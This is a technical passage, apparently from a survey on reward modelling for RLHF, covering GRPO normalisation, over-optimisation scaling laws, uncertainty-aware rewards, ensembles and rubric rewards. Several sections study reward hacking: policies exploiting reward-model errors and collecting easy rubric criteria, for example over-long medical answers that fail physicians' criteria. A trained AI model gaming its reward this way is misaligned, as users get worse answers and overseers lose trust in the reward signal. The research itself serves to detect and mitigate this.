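Of the alternatives, a *general preference model* loses the least information. It takes two answers and directly outputs the probability that people prefer the first. Unlike a single reward for each answer, it can represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies with such a model by comparing answers along several dimensions.

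This freedom requires more labels. Formenti and colleagues show why with a simple example. Take K answers to one prompt and collect n votes on every pair. Suppose the true preferences do fit a single reward, in the form

P(i preferred to j) = 1/2 + r_i − r_j

A general model with no other assumptions has to estimate each probability from the n votes on that pair. A reward model can estimate r_i from all the pairs that include answer i:

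r̂_i = (1/K) Σ_{j≠i} (share preferring i to j − 1/2)

A vote between A and C therefore also improves the estimate for A against B. Formenti and colleagues derive upper bounds on the largest error over all pairs, and the bound for the general model is larger by a factor of order √K. Typical errors follow the same pattern. If raters are nearly evenly split on every pair, the variance of the reward model's estimate is 2/K times that of the general model's. With K = 20 answers, the reward model needs a tenth as many votes for the same precision.

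Smaller errors also give a policy less to exploit, because training pushes it toward answers that the judge overrates. A single reward can therefore be the safer target, but only if the preferences fit it. In a cycle of three answers where each beats the next by 60 to 40, the estimated rewards all approach zero and the model predicts 50% for every pair. More votes only make these wrong estimates more precise. The example also uses a straight-line formula instead of Bradley–Terry, and large neural networks share information between pairs even when they are general preference models, so the real saving is probably smaller.

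### What GRPO does to the gaps

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular algorithm for training a policy on a reward model's scores, *group relative policy optimisation* or GRPO. The policy writes a group of G answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and each answer receives an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to generate that answer, and a negative one makes it less likely.

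Subtracting the mean is harmless here, since it removes only the prompt's arbitrary level. DeepSeekMath presents this as a good match for reward models trained on comparisons within a question. Dividing by the standard deviation removes something that the reward model did learn. Compare two groups of four answers:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.50, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.014 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
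| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.354 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

If these are Bradley–Terry rewards, people would prefer the best answer to the worst 51% of the time in the first group and 73% of the time in the second. Yet both groups train the policy with the same advantages, apart from a very slight difference caused by the tiny constant that most software adds to the denominator. With only two answers in a group, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that only the sign of the difference then remains. The size of the 0.405 gap is therefore lost, as the raters' disagreement already was.

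If the reward model's errors are larger than 0.02, the order of the answers in the first group is mostly noise, and training amplifies that noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and says it leads image generators to learn to exploit flaws in their reward models.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a recommender's reward is the share of 40 people who named the recommended item. If one list in a group matches one person's choice and the rest match nobody's, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One model trained this way became unstable after about 850 steps. Another trained normally once the developers also controlled the length of its lists, so the paper treats this amplification of one person's choice as a worst case.

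The division has a different effect when rewards are simply 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The standard deviation is then √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight that training in large groups gives to a small improvement in p:

1 / √(p(1 − p))

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a weight of 2 to a question the policy gets right half the time and about 10 to one it gets right 1% or 99% of the time. This may be useful if hard questions deserve extra effort, but it works poorly when outcomes involve chance. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding by Bereket and Leskovec that the division makes models overconfident about such outcomes.

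*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division and uses A_i = r_i − mean(r). The best answers in the two groups above then get advantages of 0.02 and 0.5. An older method, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that the result equals (r_i − mean(r)) × G/(G − 1).

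A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the batch consisted of these two groups, the best answers would get about 0.08 and 2.0, which preserves the ratio between them. The right choice may depend on the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.06 higher on average for expressing its uncertainty faithfully without the division. In the recommender study, dividing within each group helped the smaller model.

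### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Keeping the size of the gaps has a drawback, because very small gaps produce very small updates. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this through *reward variance*, the variance of the rewards that a model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

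(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower limit on training time rises tenfold. The formula does not include accuracy, the share of pairs the reward model puts in the right order. A reward model can order every pair correctly and still give nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained five weaker reward models to imitate it, and made a sixth by compressing the original's rewards without changing their order. The sixth was therefore perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was 0.111. One of the imitators ordered 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. They used RLOO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each reward model.

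The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are rough because they come from only about half a dozen reward models.

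Accuracy became more important as training went on. With the imitators, the true reward levelled off sooner and could even fall, as the policy learned to exploit their errors. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal when a system only picks the best of several answers. The same compressed scores can therefore be ideal for selection but poor for training. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that improves one policy quickly may barely change another if it gives that policy's answers nearly the same score.

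GRPO's division by the standard deviation would speed up training with compressed rewards. If compression multiplies every gap on a prompt by the same small factor, the division cancels that factor exactly. Dividing recovers a useful signal if the rewards are accurate but compressed, but it amplifies errors if the answers are equally good and the gaps are noise. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 could occur in both cases, and an estimate of each reward's error would help the training algorithm distinguish them.

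## Using a reward model's uncertainty in training

A reward model tends to make its worst errors on answers unlike those in its training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards answers the reward model overrates. An estimate of the reward model's uncertainty can help the training software discount high rewards that are based on little evidence.

### Over-optimisation

In *over-optimisation*, the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large "gold" reward model in place of people because enough human labels would have been too expensive. The researchers had the gold model label pairs of answers, then used those labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised policies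 against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point with the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own answers. Here π(y) is the probability of answer y under the new policy and π₀(y) its probability under the starting one. With d for the square root of this divergence, the gold reward R followed two simple curves:

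- picking the best of n answers: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, picking the best of n answers improves the chosen answer until d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Picking from more than that makes the chosen answer worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the first curve on up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they used up to 60,000.

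Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model acted like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

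The decline in true reward means that the reward model's errors are larger or more systematic on the outputs the policy moves toward during training. If the errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the optimizer's curse alone would make the true reward rise more slowly than the measured one, but not fall.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how quickly such errors grow in importance. Let β be the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy for a reward r then gives each answer a probability proportional to

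π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

If the reward model overrates an answer by 1, the answer's probability is therefore multiplied by an extra factor of e^(1/β) before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This factor is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 55 when β is 0.25.

How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

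√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They derived this from a simplified model and confirmed it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles ln M. The extra data therefore supports twice the divergence and about 41% more gain, so buying labels is an expensive way to postpone over-optimisation.

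Other remedies have limits too. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a finding that when developers train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimises less than a 1-billion-parameter one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but by less each time, and that judges with stronger reasoning are not necessarily harder to exploit.

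### Missing data and real disagreement

A reward model can be uncertain about an answer because its training data included few similar answers (*epistemic* uncertainty) or because people disagree about it (*aleatoric* uncertainty). In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) match each kind to a type of reward model. A model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer captures people's disagreement, while a Bayesian model, which keeps a distribution over its weights, captures the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

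A penalty on uncertainty from missing data keeps the policy away from answers that the reward model cannot assess, while a penalty on disagreement keeps it away from answers that divide people, even if the model predicts their views accurately. Avoiding divisive answers can be desirable. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for example, reduced jailbreaks when they ranked answers by the lowest percentile of each answer's predicted distribution. But penalising disagreement is a choice about whose objections should count, and it offers little protection against over-optimisation, because a network can predict a narrow distribution for an unfamiliar answer and be wrong.

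### Estimating the uncertainty

The most common way to estimate uncertainty is with an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained with different random seeds. The average of their rewards is the reward estimate, and the spread measures the uncertainty. Several full models take a lot of memory and computation, so the reward models often share one language model, and developers train only a small separate part for each. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares two such ensembles with two other methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single model several times with random parts switched off.

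The other is a Bayesian linear head. The language model turns each answer into a list of numbers z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training pairs, with z⁺ for the preferred answer and z⁻ for the other, and λ sets how uncertain the model is before it sees any data. Suppose z has only two entries, one for clarity and one for length, and λ is 1. If 99 training pairs differ by one unit of clarity and not in length, H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An answer with z = (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of only 0.1, because the data contain a lot of evidence about the value of clarity. An answer with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because the data contain no evidence about the value of length.

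*RewardUQ* puts an interval around each reward and calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two answers being compared don't overlap. A good method makes many correct confident predictions and few wrong ones. Of the four methods tested, the Bayesian head came first in most settings but lost to an ensemble of small heads on one training set. The starting model mattered more than the method, and the two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. These comparisons used fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show which method best prevents over-optimisation.

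All of these methods have to deal with the arbitrary level of Bradley–Terry rewards. Suppose one ensemble member gives two answers rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11. The members agree completely about the preference, but their rewards for each answer differ by 10, and the first member's reward is always lower. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore add a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero.

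### A cautious reward

Once the reward for an answer is a distribution p, the training algorithm still needs one number. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious one by imagining an opponent who can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between them. The *effective reward* is the worst result the opponent can achieve:

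r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) }

To solve this, let Z = E_p[e^(−r/β)] and let Q* be the distribution p(r) · e^(−r/β) / Z, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the divergence between Q and Q* gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) = β · KL(Q‖Q*) − β ln Z

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The minimum is therefore at Q = Q*, and

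r̃ = −β ln E_p[e^(−r/β)]

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this becomes

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

When β = 0.5, a response with mean 2.0 and variance 0.25 has an effective reward of 1.75, while one with mean 2.3 and variance 1.0 has an effective reward of 1.3. Training on effective rewards instead of means therefore switches the preference from the second response to the first. The effective rewards are equal at β = 1.25, and the second response has the higher one at any larger β.

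Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with a plus sign by assuming that the policy should make the best use of an uncertain reward, with no concern for robustness. It gives the two responses 2.25 and 3.3, so uncertainty alone does not imply caution. If p were exactly right, an algorithm that maximises expected reward would need only the mean, for the same reason that choosing by true expected values avoids the optimizer's curse. The argument for a penalty is that p is an estimate, and training moves the policy towards answers where that estimate is too high.

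Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that using the same β for the opponent and for the policy's own penalty is also a simplification. A designer could use a multiple of β instead, so σ²/(2β) is a default that still needs testing.

### Three rules for combining an ensemble

The formula connects three rules that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had tested earlier:

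- **Mean:** average the members' rewards. The effective reward approaches this as β grows.
- **Worst case:** take the lowest reward. The effective reward approaches this as β shrinks to zero.
- **Variance penalty:** subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. This is the effective reward for a normal distribution if the multiple is 1/(2β), although Coste and colleagues tuned it by hand.

Suppose four of five reward models give an answer a reward of 2 and the fifth gives it 0. The mean reward is 1.6, the lowest is 0 and the sample variance is 0.8.

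| β | Effective reward, exact | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −2.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −38.40 |

The two columns agree until β is small. The variance-penalized reward then falls far below the lowest reward that any member gave, and nothing in the ensemble justifies a result that low. A β of 0.01 worked well in Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, and at that value the formula would multiply the variance by 50. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version as a default for small ensembles, because the exact one is sensitive to a single low reward. But with five members, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%, and multiplying by 50 would magnify that error too. A designer using a small β should at least keep the result from falling below the lowest member's reward.

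All of these rules give the training algorithm a single number, but that number is now tailored to a particular training run. An effective reward computed for β = 0.5 is wrong for a run with β = 0.1, and nobody can recover the mean and variance from it. If several runs share a reward model, it is better to send each one both the mean and the variance and apply β within the run.

Hahami and colleagues support their formula with a derivation rather than training runs, so the evidence for caution comes mostly from experiments with the older rules. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five small reward models, and in some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the preferences to imitate human disagreement. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.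 With noisy labels, using the mean still led to over-optimisation, but using the worst-case or variance rule did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation on their own but needed a small drift penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

### Errors that ensemble members share

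An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree. If all five give a rambling answer a 3 when it deserves a 1, the mean and the lowest reward are both 3 and the variance is 0, so every rule above returns 3.

Eisenstein and colleagues found many such errors when they trained on human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed increasingly as training changed the policy's answers. Those that came from the same pretrained model still tended to make the same mistakes. In a summarization test judged by a larger reward model, summaries chosen from many candidates beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% with five from the same pretrained model, and 90.0%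 with five from different pretrained models.

Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent several unwanted changes in the policy's outputs. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue answers in the preference data, but about half of the policy's answers after training with the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way.

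Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be with the average of all reward models that the same training procedure could produce. If that average is biased, adding members cannot remove the bias. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences for dialogue and summaries, reached a more negative conclusion about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, whose labels came from a gold model.

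### What a Bayesian reward model achieved

Another approach makes the reward depend on fewer misleading features. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) compute the reward as a weighted sum of many factors. The factors and weights have probability distributions, cannot be negative, and start from a prior that pushes most of them towards zero. A factor that tracks something superficial can therefore end up with almost no influence.

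The Bayesian reward model was less biased towards longer answers, a bias that ensembles tend to share. On pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for the Bayesian one. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 training examples, accuracy on RewardBench was 64.5% for a single ordinary model, 65.2% for an ensemble and 72.5% for the Bayesian model. Picking the best of many answers over-optimised the ordinary model's reward, while the Bayesian model's reward stayed in line with the gold reward.

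The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the Bayesian reward raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 62.8% to 75.0%. But the eight starting scores it lists average 67.5%, so the gain is 7.5 points. Nearly all of that gain comes from two benchmarks. On one of them, the trivia test TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, probably more because the model changed how it answers than because it gained new knowledge. For a second model, the listed scores average 62.1% before training and 62.3% after.

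Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers and on average preferred the trained Llama model's answer in 51% of pairs and the original model's in 31%. This shows that training helped, but not that it helped more than training with an ordinary reward model would have. The method works mainly by changing which features affect the reward, so its results provide little evidence for or against variance penalties.

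### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A system can replace an uncertain reward with a better one instead of lowering it. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) pair a fast 8-billion-parameter preference model with DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. The fast model compares two answers and estimates its uncertainty by how far the pair lies from its training data. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 makes the comparison instead.

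The method ignores uncertainty that comes from real disagreement between people, because a stronger judge cannot settle it. Comparing pairs also avoids arbitrary reward levels, because RLOO, the training algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other answers, needs only the differences between rewards.

Xu and colleagues tested several thresholds on RewardBench and compared each with sending the same number of pairs chosen at random.

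| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, most uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 156 s | 149 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

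Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 86% of the possible improvement in 55% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing routing methods at equal numbers of calls is not quite fair. But routing by uncertainty was also more accurate at equal time, reaching 90.6% in about 540 seconds, compared with 89.1% for random routing. On RM-Bench, a harder test where style often misleads reward models, accuracy was 68.0% with no routing, 81.9% with 44.1% of pairs routed, and 88.1% with all of them routed.

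The uncertainty estimate predicts errors only weakly. Xu and colleagues report that its rank correlation with accuracy was about −0.2 on both benchmarks. Routing still works because the estimate only has to identify groups of pairs where errors are more common.

The gains in training were smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with no routing, 29.8% with 18.3% of pairs routed by uncertainty, and 28.5% with a similar share routed at random. Routing about 6.5% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, lower than no routing, so differences of one or two points may be mostly noise.

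This interface also discards most of what the stronger judge produces. DeepSeek-R1 may write more than a thousand tokens of reasoning, but the training algorithm receives only "first is better", "second is better" or "tie". Xu and colleagues convert a win into a fixed reward difference of ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is a small assumed error rate. If ε is 0.01, the difference is about 4.6 for every win, whether the better answer avoided a dangerous mistake or was slightly clearer. Asking the judge for a probability would preserve some of that distinction with little extra computation, although the designer would first have to check that the probabilities were well calibrated.

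## Combining several criteria into one reward

A judge can mark an answer on several criteria instead of giving one verdict. In a *rubric reward*, each criterion i has a weight wᵢ, the judge gives it a mark sᵢ of 1 or 0, and software computes

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3, so four optional criteria outweighed one essential criterion.

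They also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on those scores got 35.9% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training with a judge that had a reference answer but no rubric gave 31.7%, and training with a judge that had neither gave 23.9%. A rubric can therefore help a judge even if the judge outputs only one number. The single score also did better overall than the weighted sum.

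### What separate marks add, and what the sum discards

Suppose a rubric for the painkiller answer gives a weight of 1 to each of four style criteria (plain wording, brevity, friendly tone and clear layout) and a weight of 3 to the kidney warning. If the judge marks each criterion separately, a designer can see which ones an answer failed and check whether the judge was right.

Separate marks can also reduce noise. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if each mark has an independent error with variance τ², the error variance of the reward is τ²/M, where

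M = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here M is 49/13, or about 3.8, so the variance is 73% lower than for one overall mark with the same error. Real errors are partly shared, because a judge's favorable impression of an answer tends to raise every mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this *halo effect* in twelve AI judges of essays and found an average correlation of 0.26 between criteria, although the figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. If the errors in the painkiller rubric had that correlation, M would fall to about 2.2. Asking about one criterion at a time may reduce the effect, which is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so.

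Adding the marks together then discards most of the detail. Five yes-or-no marks have 32 possible patterns, but these weights give only eight totals. A reward of 4/7 can mean perfect style without the warning, or the warning with one style criterion. An answer with only the warning gets 3/7, so training favours the polished answer without the warning, which leaves the patient at risk. Faults that the rubric omits don't affect the total. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that listing what a judge should look for also permits it to ignore everything else.

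### Four rules for the same marks

A *veto* makes the reward zero if the answer fails a chosen criterion. *CARE* (2026) does this by multiplying the weighted reward by the 0-or-1 mark of each hard constraint. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a similar veto for listed pitfalls. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, applies the penalty only to the part of the rubric that contains the violated criterion.

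With *all-or-nothing groups*, an answer earns credit for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them. For the painkiller rubric, one group could contain the warning, plain wording and brevity (total weight 5), and another tone and layout (total weight 2).

The fourth rule measures *distance from an ideal profile*. It treats the weighted marks as a point in space and computes

R = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

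where D⁺ is the straight-line distance to the best possible profile and D⁻ the distance to the worst. The polished answer without the warning is at (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and the ideal is at (1, 1, 1, 1, 3), so D⁺ is 3. Its distance from the all-zero profile is √4 = 2, which gives a reward of 2/5.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Veto on the warning | All-or-nothing groups | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
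| All four style criteria, no warning | 0.57 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Warning only | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Warning, plain wording and brevity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the veto and the distance rule rank the bare warning above the polished answer. No choice of groups can do this, because if the warning shares a group with any style criterion, the bare warning earns nothing, and if the warning has its own group, the polished answer still earns at least as much as before. Grouping does change how much the policy gains by completing an answer. Adding the warning to the polished answer raises the reward by 0.71 with these groups, compared with 0.43 with the sum.

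The distance rule favours the warning because squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. Under this rule, a warning of weight w outweighs n style criteria of weight 1 if w is greater than √n, while under the sum w must be greater than n. A warning of weight 3 therefore outweighs up to eight style criteria instead of two, though a rubric with enough style criteria would still outweigh it.

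### How policies collect easy criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, using a weighted sum as the reward, and measured the model's coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* was its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. *Appropriateness* was its score on separate physician-written criteria about whether the answer made the right decision for the user, for example whether it stated an emergency referral clearly.

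Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy wrote answers four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case. A language model did the scoring, but a decline also appeared in two other comparisons that used no rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose them in 94%.

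The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A designer can run the same check on any rubric with only some judge calls.

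The proposed remedy, *ProRubric*, sorts the criteria into two to five all-or-nothing groups that follow the steps of a medical protocol. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels its credit. If the policy meets criteria independently, the marginal value of making one criterion more likely is the group's share of the total weight times the probability that the answer meets the rest of the group. If the policy writes plainly 90% of the time, writes briefly 90% of the time, and includes the kidney warning 10% of the time, the groups above lower the marginal value of brevity from 0.14 under the sum to 0.06 and raise that of the warning from 0.43 to 0.58.

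| Reward for the 4B medical policy | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, changed weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

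Every change to how the judge combined the criteria helped, while changing the weights or shortening the answers hardly helped. Partial credit for each group worked as well as strict all-or-nothing credit, and so did one score for the whole checklist, which is much simpler. In science, however, the single score and the grouped original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

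ProRubric only partly solves the problem. Its policy remained 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, probably because the software still adds up the group scores and so rewards extra material. The effect of using a weighted sum also depends on the task. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

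Some criteria make sense only if an answer meets another one first. An answer should get little credit for using evidence well if the evidence is false. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, address this with a method called GEAR. A language model first maps which criteria depend on which. If the judge gives criterion i a probability pᵢ, and i depends on criterion j, GEAR replaces pᵢ with

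qᵢ = pᵢ · (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ)

Here qⱼ is the adjusted probability for criterion j, and λ is the share of credit for criterion i that the answer keeps if it fails j. λ is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if criterion i does not apply without j. If criterion i has several dependencies, GEAR multiplies their factors.

Suppose the painkiller rubric also rewards clear advice on what to do about the kidney risk, and this criterion depends strongly on the warning. If the judge gives the advice 0.9 and the warning 0.1, the advice score falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. If the judge is unsure about the warning and gives it 0.45, the advice score falls to 0.50. A hard gate with a cut-off at 0.5 would reduce the advice score to 0 in both cases.

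Lv and colleagues trained two policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than ignoring the dependencies. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept only 23% of the credit that answers deserved, while GEAR kept 65%. GEAR depends on a correct map. Annotators judged 92% of a sample of the map's links valid, but nobody measured how many links the map missed. An option that takes less work is to write the condition into the criterion, for example "gives the kidney warning and says what to do about it". Rewriting criteria this way and then using the ordinary sum achieved about half of GEAR's improvement.

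### The cost of a veto

If the judge wrongly fails an answer on even one veto criterion, the answer loses its whole reward. Suppose the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a good answer on each veto criterion. That answer then gets zero 5% of the time with one veto, 23% with five and 40% with ten. Lv and colleagues' hard gate removed credit only from dependent criteria, so a veto on the whole reward could do more damage with the same judge.

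With the veto, the error can also change the order of the answers. Suppose the judge overlooks the warning in a complete painkiller answer, and the other answers in the group contain only the warning. With the sum, the complete answer gets 4/7 and still ranks above the others, which get 3/7. With the veto, it gets 0 and ranks last, so training makes the best answer less likely.

False marks are common enough to affect training. *RAR^2* (2026) had a judge mark the same answers repeatedly and found that unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. Its method keeps a criterion for a group of answers only if real differences between the answers probably account for at least half the variance in the averaged marks. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 49.7 on HealthBench, compared with 46.2 for one trained on the averaged marks for every criterion.

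The method sensibly lets designers exempt safety criteria from removal, but a safety criterion too noisy to pass this test is also too noisy to use as a veto. If each mark has a 5% error rate, taking the majority of three independent marks would reduce false vetoes to about 0.7%. Always taking the judge's most likely output also gives stable marks, but it lowered their agreement with experts by more than 15%.

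A veto can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If every answer in a group lacks the warning, all the rewards are zero and GRPO has no differences to use. ProRubric reports a similar problem. When all the criteria were put into one group, about two-thirds of the sampled groups of answers had identical rewards.

### Unequal score ranges

Many judges give each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no, usually based on the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *gain* Δ as its average score when answers meet it minus its average score when they don't. A criterion with nominal weight w has an effective weight of wΔ. If the gain is 20 for each style criterion but 5 for the kidney warning, the effective weights are 20 and 15, so the warning counts for less than good layout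 even though its nominal weight is 3 and layout's is 1.

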